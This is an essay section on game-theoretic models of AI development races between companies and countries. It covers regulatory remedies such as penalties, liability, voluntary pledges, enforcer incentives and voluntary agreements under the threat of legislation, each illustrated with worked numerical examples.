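*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the argument its best-known form for AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

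A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

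*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for capability all make the outcome more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
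|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous here, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model restrained themselves more easily when they could see each other. The results differ because these teams choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, and no team can retaliate in a later round.

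The case for compulsion is easiest to see with five teams, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities. Each team has a one in five chance of winning whether they all choose a safety level of 0.4 or all choose 1, because equal cuts in safety give no team an advantage. In the race, each team's expected payoff is 0.4/5, or 0.08. If a rule forced them all to take full precautions, each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.2. Every team would therefore vote for the rule, but it would need enforcement because they would all break it otherwise.

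Armstrong and colleagues did not propose penalties themselves. They suggested building trust, sharing technology, merging teams, and agreeing to leave the equilibrium when it was especially dangerous. The teams in their model may also be more reckless than real ones, because all they lose in a disaster is the prize.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. If more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger part of them on speed, so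 AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that this happens because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster, because a common rule would relieve the pressure on the company and stopping alone would not.

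In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly also leads its rivals to slow down, and everyone may be better off. Compulsion is therefore not the only remedy, but rivals will believe a company only if it has some way to bind itself. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but UChicago Harris reports that they can make it safer when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work. A rule that only capped computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in such a market.

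The finding that more competitors mean more danger depends on the model. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness, and that the danger comes from having at least two. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium. This weakens the case for merging companies and strengthens the case for a rule that nobody can opt out of.

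### Two countries and a cost they share

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, models countries instead of firms. It assumes that exactly one of two equal countries will develop AGI. The country that develops it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Both lose *c* if either accelerates.

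Accelerating while the other holds back pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in an assurance game. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 2.4.

| Outcome for one country | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Both accelerate | 4 | 3 |
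| It holds back alone | 1.6 | 0.6 |

If its rival accelerates, a country loses 2.4 by holding back, however large *c* is, because it bears *c* either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy AGI and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing at all. That is too strong as a general claim, because in the RAND model a larger *c* removes the temptation to accelerate first. The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. If a racer can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, as the leader can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough danger can end the race.

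With *c* at 2, a penalty above 0.4 for accelerating would make mutual restraint stable, and one above 2.4 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Sovereign countries have no authority above them to impose either penalty, so Abraham and colleagues emphasise shared knowledge of the risks and ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

They also let the race last several rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive. If countries commit to one pace until it does, mutual restraint is stable when

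((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *p* is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. *C* is the interim return to a country when both hold back, and *F* is its return from accelerating alone. With the figures above and *c* at 2, restraint has to earn only about 0.04 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each. At 50% it has to earn 0.4 more, and at 90% it has to earn 3.6 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close. Retaliation can help in another version of the model, most reliably when AGI seems far off.

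### How large a penalty has to be

In the six-developer dilemma, a developer gains 1.5 by skipping the precaution. If a regulator catches every breach, a penalty of at least 1.5 removes the temptation. If it catches half of them, the penalty must be at least 3, because a developer that skips the precaution is penalized only half the time. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be at least 15.

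If the most a developer can lose is 2 and the regulator catches half of all breaches, the largest possible fine costs the developer 1 on average, and breaking the rules still leaves it 0.5 ahead. No fine will deter it unless the regulator catches at least three breaches in four.

When the penalty is large enough, developers don't need to trust each other. Suppose the fine is 2 and the regulator catches everyone. A developer with five careful rivals gets 3.5 if it is careful and 3 if it isn't. With five careless rivals, it gets −1.5 if it is careful and −2 if it isn't. Care is better in every case, so universal care is the only equilibrium, whereas under the threat of retaliation universal carelessness was always an equilibrium too. Since all six developers comply, nobody pays the fine, and each is 3.5 better off than without the rule. They would still gain if inspections cost each of them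 3.

Even a fine too small to deter anyone by itself can help in the all-or-nothing game, where developers want to be careful if the others are. Without a fine, each developer needs to see at least a 42% chance that all its rivals will comply before it will comply too. A fine of 1 that is sure to be imposed lowers that threshold to 25%.

The regulator has to know how much a developer gains by cheating. If reaching the market first is worth 20, a fine designed to deter cheating for a gain of 1.5 will be too small to stop it.

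### When nobody is left to pay

Courts can also penalise carelessness by making companies pay for the harm they cause. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984). Liability has advantages because companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and precautions, and because courts only have to act when something goes wrong. But a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, or may escape a lawsuit altogether, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to it. Both problems favour regulation.

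Suppose a company can take a precaution that costs 2.5 and eliminates a 1% chance of a disaster that would do damage of 1,000. The precaution is well worth taking because it prevents an expected loss of 10. But if the company owns only 50, a court can take no more than that, so its expected loss from a lawsuit is only 0.5. It would need to own at least 250 for liability alone to make the precaution worthwhile. After a large enough catastrophe, there might also be no court and no victims left to bring a lawsuit.

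This favours rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, audits and halts. A fine has to outweigh what a company gains by cheating, but an effective halt prevents the gain. A developer that cannot release an untested model never gets the extra 1.5, however few assets it has.

Compulsory rules are less necessary for ordinary faults than for rare catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI firms to prevent many kinds of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

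Better-designed liability might not end the race either. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study firms that can either deploy an AI system now or test it first. They find that a monopolist's incentives match society's when the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the combined benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain twice as much as the company, it should pay for a third of the harm. But with two firms, the advantage of being first can lead both to deploy early, even when liability is set correctly and they would earn more together by waiting. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be warranted.

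In the same model, firms can also make the opposite mistake and wait too long. When testing reveals little and the two systems are similar, each firm may wait for the other to try its system on the public. A rule that required further delay would then make things worse. However, the model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and so prevent any further harm. This assumption favours early release, because a company may not be able to withdraw a system that it has lost control of.

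### Why professional norms are too weak

Self-regulation by the profession might seem better if regulators are slow and companies have the expertise. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) take this option seriously in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists who had paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) agreed on safety measures for resuming it. Those measures shaped the field's later standards.

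Such norms work when a profession agrees on what it wants and when disapproval from colleagues matters more than what a person could gain by breaking the norms. Asilomar could not restrain people outside the profession's social circles or people whose rewards came from elsewhere, and it did not prevent the later creation of gene-edited babies. The Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, which was modelled on it, agreed on principles but adopted no concrete measures to contain risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that Microsoft and Google fired members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified.

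For the six developers, lost standing is also a penalty, but probably a small one. If the loss amounts to 0.5, it may prevent a breach worth 0.3 but will not prevent one worth 1.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the profits and military advantages from AI to far outweigh any professional sanction.

National law can impose larger penalties. Companies cannot ignore it as easily as states ignore treaties, and even a jurisdiction that lags in AI can fine a company like Google billions of dollars. Emery-Xu and colleagues think national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, where countries can choose different rules on, say, privacy with little harm. National standards are less suited to governing development, because a country that restricts only its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare relying on them for this to hoping that unilateral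 disarmament will bring world peace. National rules are also hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and governments sometimes exempt national security work from them.

### What regulators don't know, and where developers can go

Shavell's point about knowledge remains a serious objection to regulation. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that AI is too complex and fast-moving for ordinary bureaucracies. A government may regulate the wrong thing if it acts early, but if it waits, people it cannot control may already have the technology.

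This problem undermines one attractive form of penalty, a tax equal to the expected harm from a developer's system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that such a tax cannot produce the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. A developer that sees no danger responds to the tax differently from one that sees a lot. An earlier version of the paper also pointed out that such taxes are hard to apply when limited liability protects developers.

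They propose instead that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or must undergo a controlled trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator need not know as much as the developer at the start, because the procedure produces the missing information. But the procedure is only as reliable as the trial. If the trial cannot detect a dangerous capability, the regulator will approve the system, perhaps giving the public more confidence in it than it deserves.

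Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest another partial answer: letting specialists inside government agencies write the standards and coordinate them with their counterparts abroad. This combines expertise with legal force, though the agencies still have to compete with AI companies to recruit these specialists.

The other main objection is that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. A government can reduce the incentive to move by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they are based. The United States does this in aviation by refusing entry to airlines that do not meet its safety standards. Moving is harder for a frontier developer than for most software companies, because training the largest models requires enormous computing power and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Governments that control parts of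 this supply chain can affect development abroad.

Controlling access to its market gives a government little influence over a developer that doesn't need customers there, or over a foreign military programme that sells nothing. A rule on sales also doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. To regulate that model, regulators need the right to inspect its development, which they have only where their own law applies or another government agrees to let them in.

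## Pledges that are optional to make and punished when broken

Self-interest and penalties can support each other, as the small fine did in the all-or-nothing game. Suppose that skipping the precaution in that game brings a certain penalty of 1.5. A developer that gives its five rivals a probability *p* of all complying then takes the precaution if

6*p* − 2.5 > −1.5,

which means that *p* has to be above 1/6, or about 17%, instead of 42%. If the rivals decide independently, each of them has to seem about 70% likely to comply, because 0.7 to the fifth power is about 17%. Without the penalty the figure was 84%.

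| Penalty for skipping | Needed confidence that all five comply | Needed confidence in each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 80% |
| 1 | 25% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 70% |
| 2 | 8% | 61% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |

Only the last penalty equals what a developer gives up by taking the precaution, so only that one makes a developer comply whatever it expects its rivals to do. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer that is sure a rival will cheat still skips the precaution, because it would rather lose 1.5 than 2.5. The smaller penalty works by reassuring developers that already wanted to comply. A developer that thinks each rival is 80% likely to be careful would skip the precaution without the penalty but take it with the penalty. It also has reason to raise its 80% estimate, since its rivals face the same penalty.

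A company may therefore want others to be able to penalise it. Askell and colleagues suggest that a developer might create an incentive for itself as a commitment mechanism, and that well-designed incentives would improve all five of their factors for cooperation. This depends on the developers being in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a penalty smaller than the gain from breaking the pledge would not change a developer's choice.

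The penalty described so far applies to everyone. A milder arrangement lets each developer choose whether to make a pledge, and penalises only those that make it and then break it.

### A race between safe and unsafe teams

The best-developed model of such pledges builds on an earlier one without them. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two teams racing through a series of development rounds towards a large prize. A safe team pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. In each round the two also divide an income *b* from their current products in proportion to their speeds. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use this version of the round payoffs:

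| A team's payoff in one round | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

In the main example *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, so these payoffs are 1 and 0.6 for a safe team and 2.4 and 2 for an unsafe one. The prize matters much more, since it is worth 10,000. A safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, and an unsafe team needs about 67. Teams that finish together split the prize. An unsafe team takes all of it if its rival is safe, but with probability *d* a disaster destroys everything the unsafe team has gained.

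The paper's formulas give these average payoffs per round, prize included:

| Risk of disaster (*d*) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23 | 46 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if *d* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. To work out which behaviour will prevail, Han and his co-authors simulate a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs. Teams tend to copy those doing better and occasionally try something else at random, rather than calculating their best strategy. In a large population, safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires *d* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78.

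When the risk is below 0.33, unsafe work is better for the teams collectively, and they choose it. When the risk is above 0.78, safe work is better and prevails. Between these values, all the teams would be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work takes over.

The middle region contains both games from the first section. At a risk of 0.6, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, since a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. At 0.7, they are in an assurance game. A team with a safe rival gets 51 by being safe and 46 by being unsafe, but it gets almost nothing if it is safe and its rival isn't. The game changes at a risk of about 0.67, so a moderate increase in risk can turn a problem that needs strong penalties into one where reassurance might be enough.

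### Why punishing every risk-taker can backfire

Punishment in these models slows a team down. Suppose an authority cuts every unsafe team's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Unsafe teams are now slower than safe ones, so safe work spreads. At a risk of 0.6 this helps, because two teams that would have averaged 31 each now average 51. At a risk of 0.2 it hurts, because two teams that would have averaged 62 each also average 51, about a sixth less.

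Han, Pereira and colleagues had already found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) that punishment could either usefully slow unsafe teams or reduce innovation through over-regulation. They also found that, in several scenarios, rewarding safe teams could speed up development while keeping it safe.

A regulator could avoid the harm by punishing unsafe work only in the middle region, but it would have to know how dangerous the work was and how much faster it made the teams. Han and colleagues doubt that a regulator could find this out in time. They propose instead to let each team choose whether to pledge to work safely, and to punish teams that break their pledge.

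### Five ways to respond to a pledge

Before each race, the two teams can agree to work safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and it costs each of them something to make. A team then follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | Accepts the pledge? | When both accept | When there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Works safely and punishes a cheat | Works unsafely |
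| Non-punishing signer | Yes | Works safely | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Works unsafely |
| Independent safe team | No | – | Works safely |

Nobody punishes a team that openly takes risks without signing, but it loses its rival's restraint, which is the main deterrent in the model. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe team gets 61 against a rival that is always safe, but only 31 against a signer, which drops its own precautions when there is no agreement. Two signers get 51 each, less the cost of the agreement. At a risk of 0.2, two signers still get 51 each before that cost, but open risk-takers get 62. So if the agreement's cost is low, signing is worthwhile in almost exactly the races where two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones.

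Punishment is aimed at cheats, the teams that break their pledges and would otherwise collect 61 from rivals that trusted them. Han and his co-authors first let the victim punish. In one case, this slows the cheat by 1 and the victim by only 0.3, leaving the cheat at speed 0.5 and the victim at 0.7, so the victim is now faster. In the other case, it slows both by 1, which stops the victim while the cheat continues at 0.5.

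In the simulations, open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, punishing signers dominated in the first part of the middle region, and independent safe teams dominated at higher risks. Without the option of a pledge, punishment that was effective and took little from the punisher suppressed unsafe work across much of the low-risk region, where unsafe work left the teams better off. Punishment that took more from the punisher had the opposite problem and left unsafe work common across much of the middle region. Pledges reduced both problems. At a risk of 0.6, they made unsafe work less frequent for most combinations of the cheat's loss and the punishing victim's loss. But some cheats survived where victims lost a lot by punishing.

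An outside institution can punish instead, and Han and his co-authors mention the European Union and the United Nations as examples. The teams then give up nothing to enforce the rules, and the results are similar. A penalty half as large, which slows a cheat to the speed of a safe team, made less difference in the middle region. It also caused less over-regulation when the institution punished every unsafe team instead of only pledge-breakers.

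Pledges have also increased cooperation in models unrelated to AI. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that asking for a commitment beforehand produced more cooperation than costly punishment without one. Cooperation was substantial when the agreement cost little compared with its benefits, and requiring high compensation from those who broke it drove out those who signed in bad faith.

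### When the harm falls on people outside the race

The only loss this model counts from a disaster is the risk-taker's winnings. "Collectively better" therefore means better for the racing teams, and the low-risk region includes any race in which they benefit from endangering everyone else.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a disaster also harms outsiders, by *k* times what the unsafe team stood to win. When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, as it is here, safe work is better for everyone taken together if

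*d* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *k*).

| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the team's possible winnings | Safe work is better overall if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

The teams' own calculation does not change. If the risk is 20% and the harm is ten times the winnings, each of two unsafe teams gains about 11 per round compared with safe work, while outsiders can expect to lose about 154 per round for each team. Both teams will refuse the pledge, and the scheme's rules do not allow anyone to punish them for refusing. Penalizing all risk-taking, which looked like over-regulation before, would now be correct.

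Optional pledges are seriously limited because they help developers reach an outcome that the developers themselves prefer, which, as with Fudenberg and Koh's firms, may still be far too dangerous for everyone else. For a safer outcome, something outside the pledge, such as a credible threat of legislation, has to leave developers worse off if they refuse.

There is some basis for treating disasters as harms to the developers themselves. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users, whereas countries with nuclear weapons are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. But these harms can also reach other people.

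In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues let a safe team lose part or all of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. In a short race this hardly affects the results, because the safe team has already lost the prize and has only its 0.6 per round left to lose. In a long race, where income matters more than the prize, sharing the loss makes unsafe work more common, because safe teams end up with less and fewer teams copy them. The supplement does not cover disasters that take more from the safe team than its payoff in the race, as in models where a catastrophe ends both firms or harms both states.

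In long races, teams can also be too cautious, judged by their own earnings. With the same payoffs and no monitoring, a team that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move outcompetes unsafe teams once the risk is above 0.25. Between that level and 0.5, however, two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones. Harm to outsiders could reverse this judgement as well.

### More teams, and no second chance

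The races with pledges each have two teams. In the 2019 supplement, which has no pledges, Han and colleagues also solve the model for larger groups. With five teams instead of two, the region in which safe work is better but unsafe work prevails grows from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and that team wins.

Having more teams makes a pledge more useful but also harder to sustain. With two teams, a signer can credibly threaten to drop its precautions if the other refuses to sign, because a safe team facing an unsafe one gets almost nothing anyway. Suppose instead that five of the six developers in the prisoner's dilemma have signed and the sixth refuses. The five get 2.5 each if they keep their precautions and 0 if they all drop them, so they have good reason to continue, and the refuser gets 5 without taking any precautions.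 In a winner-takes-all race, the five may well drop their precautions, in which case a single refusal ends everyone's restraint. Han and colleagues expect the same broad lessons to hold for larger groups but leave pledges among many teams to future work.

One way to deal with a refuser is to make the pledge binding only if all six developers sign, with a penalty above 1.5 for breaking it. Each developer then gets 3.5 if it joins the other five and 0 if it blocks the agreement, so it can no longer refuse and still benefit from the others' care. But this gives each of the six a veto, and a seventh developer could still enter later without signing.

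The way teams learn in the model also fits rare catastrophes poorly. Teams learn that unsafe work is a mistake by watching unsafe teams fail and copying the ones that succeeded. This is reasonable for an industry with many projects and frequent, survivable setbacks. But if no one survives the first disaster, no one can learn from it, and until it happens the careless teams look like the successful ones.

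The model also assumes that every team can tell, early enough for the punishment to affect the race, whether its rival has broken the pledge. If the rival's breach is discovered only after it has won the prize, the punishment does not hurt it.

### Why would the enforcer enforce?

The pledge model leaves out the costs and interests of the institution that punishes broken pledges. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes them in a model with three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding when users adopt the system, so the model fits private auditors better than a tax-funded agency, although governments may well delegate enforcement to such auditors.

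In the basic version, regulators never gain by enforcing. A regulator that enforces pays for monitoring and for each punishment but receives the same funding as one that does nothing. Larger fines for developers don't help, because the regulator still gains nothing by imposing them.

Alalawi and colleagues first try paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In one of their examples, monitoring costs 0.5 and a catch brings a net reward of 1.5. If all users adopt the system, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers save 0.5 by cutting corners and lose 1.5 if a regulator catches them, so they comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and unsafe work returns.

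Their second remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and refuse any system under a regulator with a bad one. A regulator that neglects its job then loses its funding, which is 4 in the example. If enforcement costs 0.5, this breaks the cycle, because enforcement is worthwhile even when every developer is already safe, as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt a system under a good regulator. If enforcement costs 5, the funding cannot cover it. When unsafe AI also harms its users, safety, regulation and trust all fail to develop.

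The high-cost case is plausible for frontier AI because evaluators need expensive computing power and compete with developers for staff. Alalawi and colleagues recommend building government expertise, subsidising promising evaluators and publishing which regulators have reliable methods. This suggests that the public should be able to check the enforcer's record as well as those of the six developers.

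However, users who refuse a product protect only themselves, so they may be the wrong people to discipline a regulator if the main danger is to bystanders. There are also no outside users to refuse a model that a company keeps for internal use.

### A matchmaker instead of an authority

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) tries to do without any coercive authority. The paper starts from a 2025 race model by D. Tan, in which companies deploy a dangerous system because they would rather be first than second. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 5, with 80% going to the first company and 20% to the second. If it is not, the disaster costs each company 10. Deployment costs the first company 1 in either case. The first company can then expect to lose 4 and the second 4.5, so each prefers to be first, although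 both would be better off if nobody deployed. With the other numbers unchanged, this trap exists whenever a safe system is worth between about 3.3 and 15. To remove the trap whatever the system is worth, safety research would have to raise the probability of safe deployment to about 97%.

Kapelko proposes to pay for that research through a matchmaker that arranges voluntary deals between AI companies, for example to share computing power, data or technical discoveries. Each deal makes both companies more valuable but also brings dangerous deployment closer. The matchmaker therefore charges a Pigouvian fee, which equals the harm an activity imposes on others, and spends the money on alignment research. Companies use the matchmaker because the fee is lower than the cost of finding, negotiating and verifying a deal themselves.

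A company that bypasses the matchmaker is excluded from future deals. Suppose there is one deal per period, each deal brings a company 5, and its half of the fee is 1. Bypassing the matchmaker saves the company 1 once, but it then loses 4 in every later period. By Kapelko's condition, bypassing is not worthwhile if the company values the next period more than a fifth as much as the present one. The threat of exclusion depends on the same conditions as a grim trigger.

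The fee is harder to set because it has to equal the extra expected harm and still be smaller than the gain from the deal. By Kapelko's formulas, both amounts grow in proportion to how productive the cooperation is, so whether a fee can meet both conditions depends instead on how the companies' value compares with the size of the possible disaster. If the disaster would cost the world a thousand times what the companies are worth, the correct fee may exceed the gain from any deal, in which case the matchmaker will collect nothing. A lower fee would raise money, but companies would then pay for only part of the danger they add.

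The funded research might also make things worse. Kapelko shows that if too much of it advances capabilities instead of safety, arranging more deals cannot make the scheme work. Under a stricter measure of accumulated safety, a very large volume of deals is counterproductive if any of the work advances capabilities at all. The matchmaker would therefore have to screen each project for its effect on capabilities, and Kapelko accepts that there is no agreed way to do this for interpretability research. The scheme also has to start well before companies are close to deploying dangerous systems, or the fund will grow too slowly.

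National AI programmes could stay out. Kapelko replies that the United States and China already refuse most cooperation with each other, through export controls and limits on investment, so staying out would not give them the benefits of cooperation without the fee. But then the threat of exclusion gives them no reason to join, and Kapelko concedes that a state with enough resources could reach dangerous deployment by itself.

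## Self-regulation under the threat of law: chemicals and nuclear power

A company that bypasses Kapelko's matchmaker loses future deals, but nobody can compel it to do anything. A legislature can compel companies, and if they expect a compulsory rule unless they improve, they may improve voluntarily to prevent it. The penalty is the rule itself, which falls on the whole industry, including the companies that behaved well.

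### What a company will do to avoid a law

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. Suppose a rule would cost a company 10 and has a 40% chance of passing. The company's expected cost is 4, so it will spend up to 4 on voluntary measures that are certain to prevent the rule. If the chance of the rule is only 10%, it will spend no more than 1, so a weaker threat produces less voluntary action. If the measures would merely cut the chance from 40% to 20%, they are worth at most 2 to the company.

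However, the same spending may produce more benefit under a voluntary agreement than under a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier version of the paper, noted that voluntary agreements can give companies more flexibility and reduce administrative costs. Suppose the rule would bring public benefits of 30, the company could provide the same benefits for 5 instead of 10 if it chose its own methods, and half the benefits would cost half as much.

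| Chance that the rule passes | Most the company will spend | Most benefit it will agree to provide | Benefit the public can expect by waiting for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 40% | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| 80% | 8 | 30 (for only 5) | 24 |

At 40%, any agreement providing between 12 and 24 leaves both sides at least as well off as waiting. Segerson and Miceli conclude that such agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on factors including the strength of the threat and who has the bargaining power. A regulator in a strong bargaining position gets 24 and one in a weak position gets 12. Both get less than the 30 the rule would have brought, but the rule might never have passed.

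Greater potential harm changes the company's limit of 4 only if it makes legislators more likely to act or leads them to write a stricter rule. Otherwise, the company will spend at most 4 even if the rule would prevent damage of 3,000 instead of 30.

When an industry has several companies, preventing a law is a public good for them, so each would like the others to pay for it. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied an industry that faces a tax on emissions unless it meets a joint target. They found that some firms still have an incentive to take part even though the others free ride. Suppose each of six developers would gain 4 by preventing a law, and precautions costing 10 in total would satisfy legislators. Three developers can share the cost at about 3.3 each. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would have to pay 5 each, more than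 they would gain, so they would give up and the law would pass. The other three developers pay nothing and gain 4 each.

That may be enough for emissions, where only the total matters, but if safety depends on the least careful developer, three careful ones may achieve very little.

### Keeping the public from campaigning

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) traces the threat of law to the people who would campaign for it. Organising and lobbying take time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by improving enough that a law would no longer be worth the effort.

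Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the public, and a campaign that is sure to succeed would cost 8. If companies voluntarily provide 22, the law would add only 8, the cost of the campaign, so nobody has a reason to campaign. The public then has 22, the same as it would have had after paying for the campaign, while the companies avoid the last and perhaps most expensive improvements. But if the campaign would cost 25, companies need to provide only 5, so the public gets less when it is harder to organise.

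Maxwell and colleagues also looked at data on toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases. This supports the theory, but membership may also grow where customers and employees care more about pollution, and their concern would put pressure on companies even if no law were likely.

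Voluntary action is better for the public than a law if it achieves about as much at a lower cost, or if the law would probably have failed. It is worse if it prevents a stricter law that would otherwise have passed. The public can also lose if it cannot tell whether the improvements are real, or if companies abandon them once the campaign ends. Because restarting a campaign costs money, companies can let their standards slip a little without provoking one.

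Voluntary programmes may also involve no threat of law at all. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) argued that government programmes offering companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals may be weak tools, used when political opposition rules out a tax. Companies in such a programme have little reason to do anything expensive.

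### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid to guide how regulators use the law. Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they persuade and advise companies. If a company does not respond, they move up to warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

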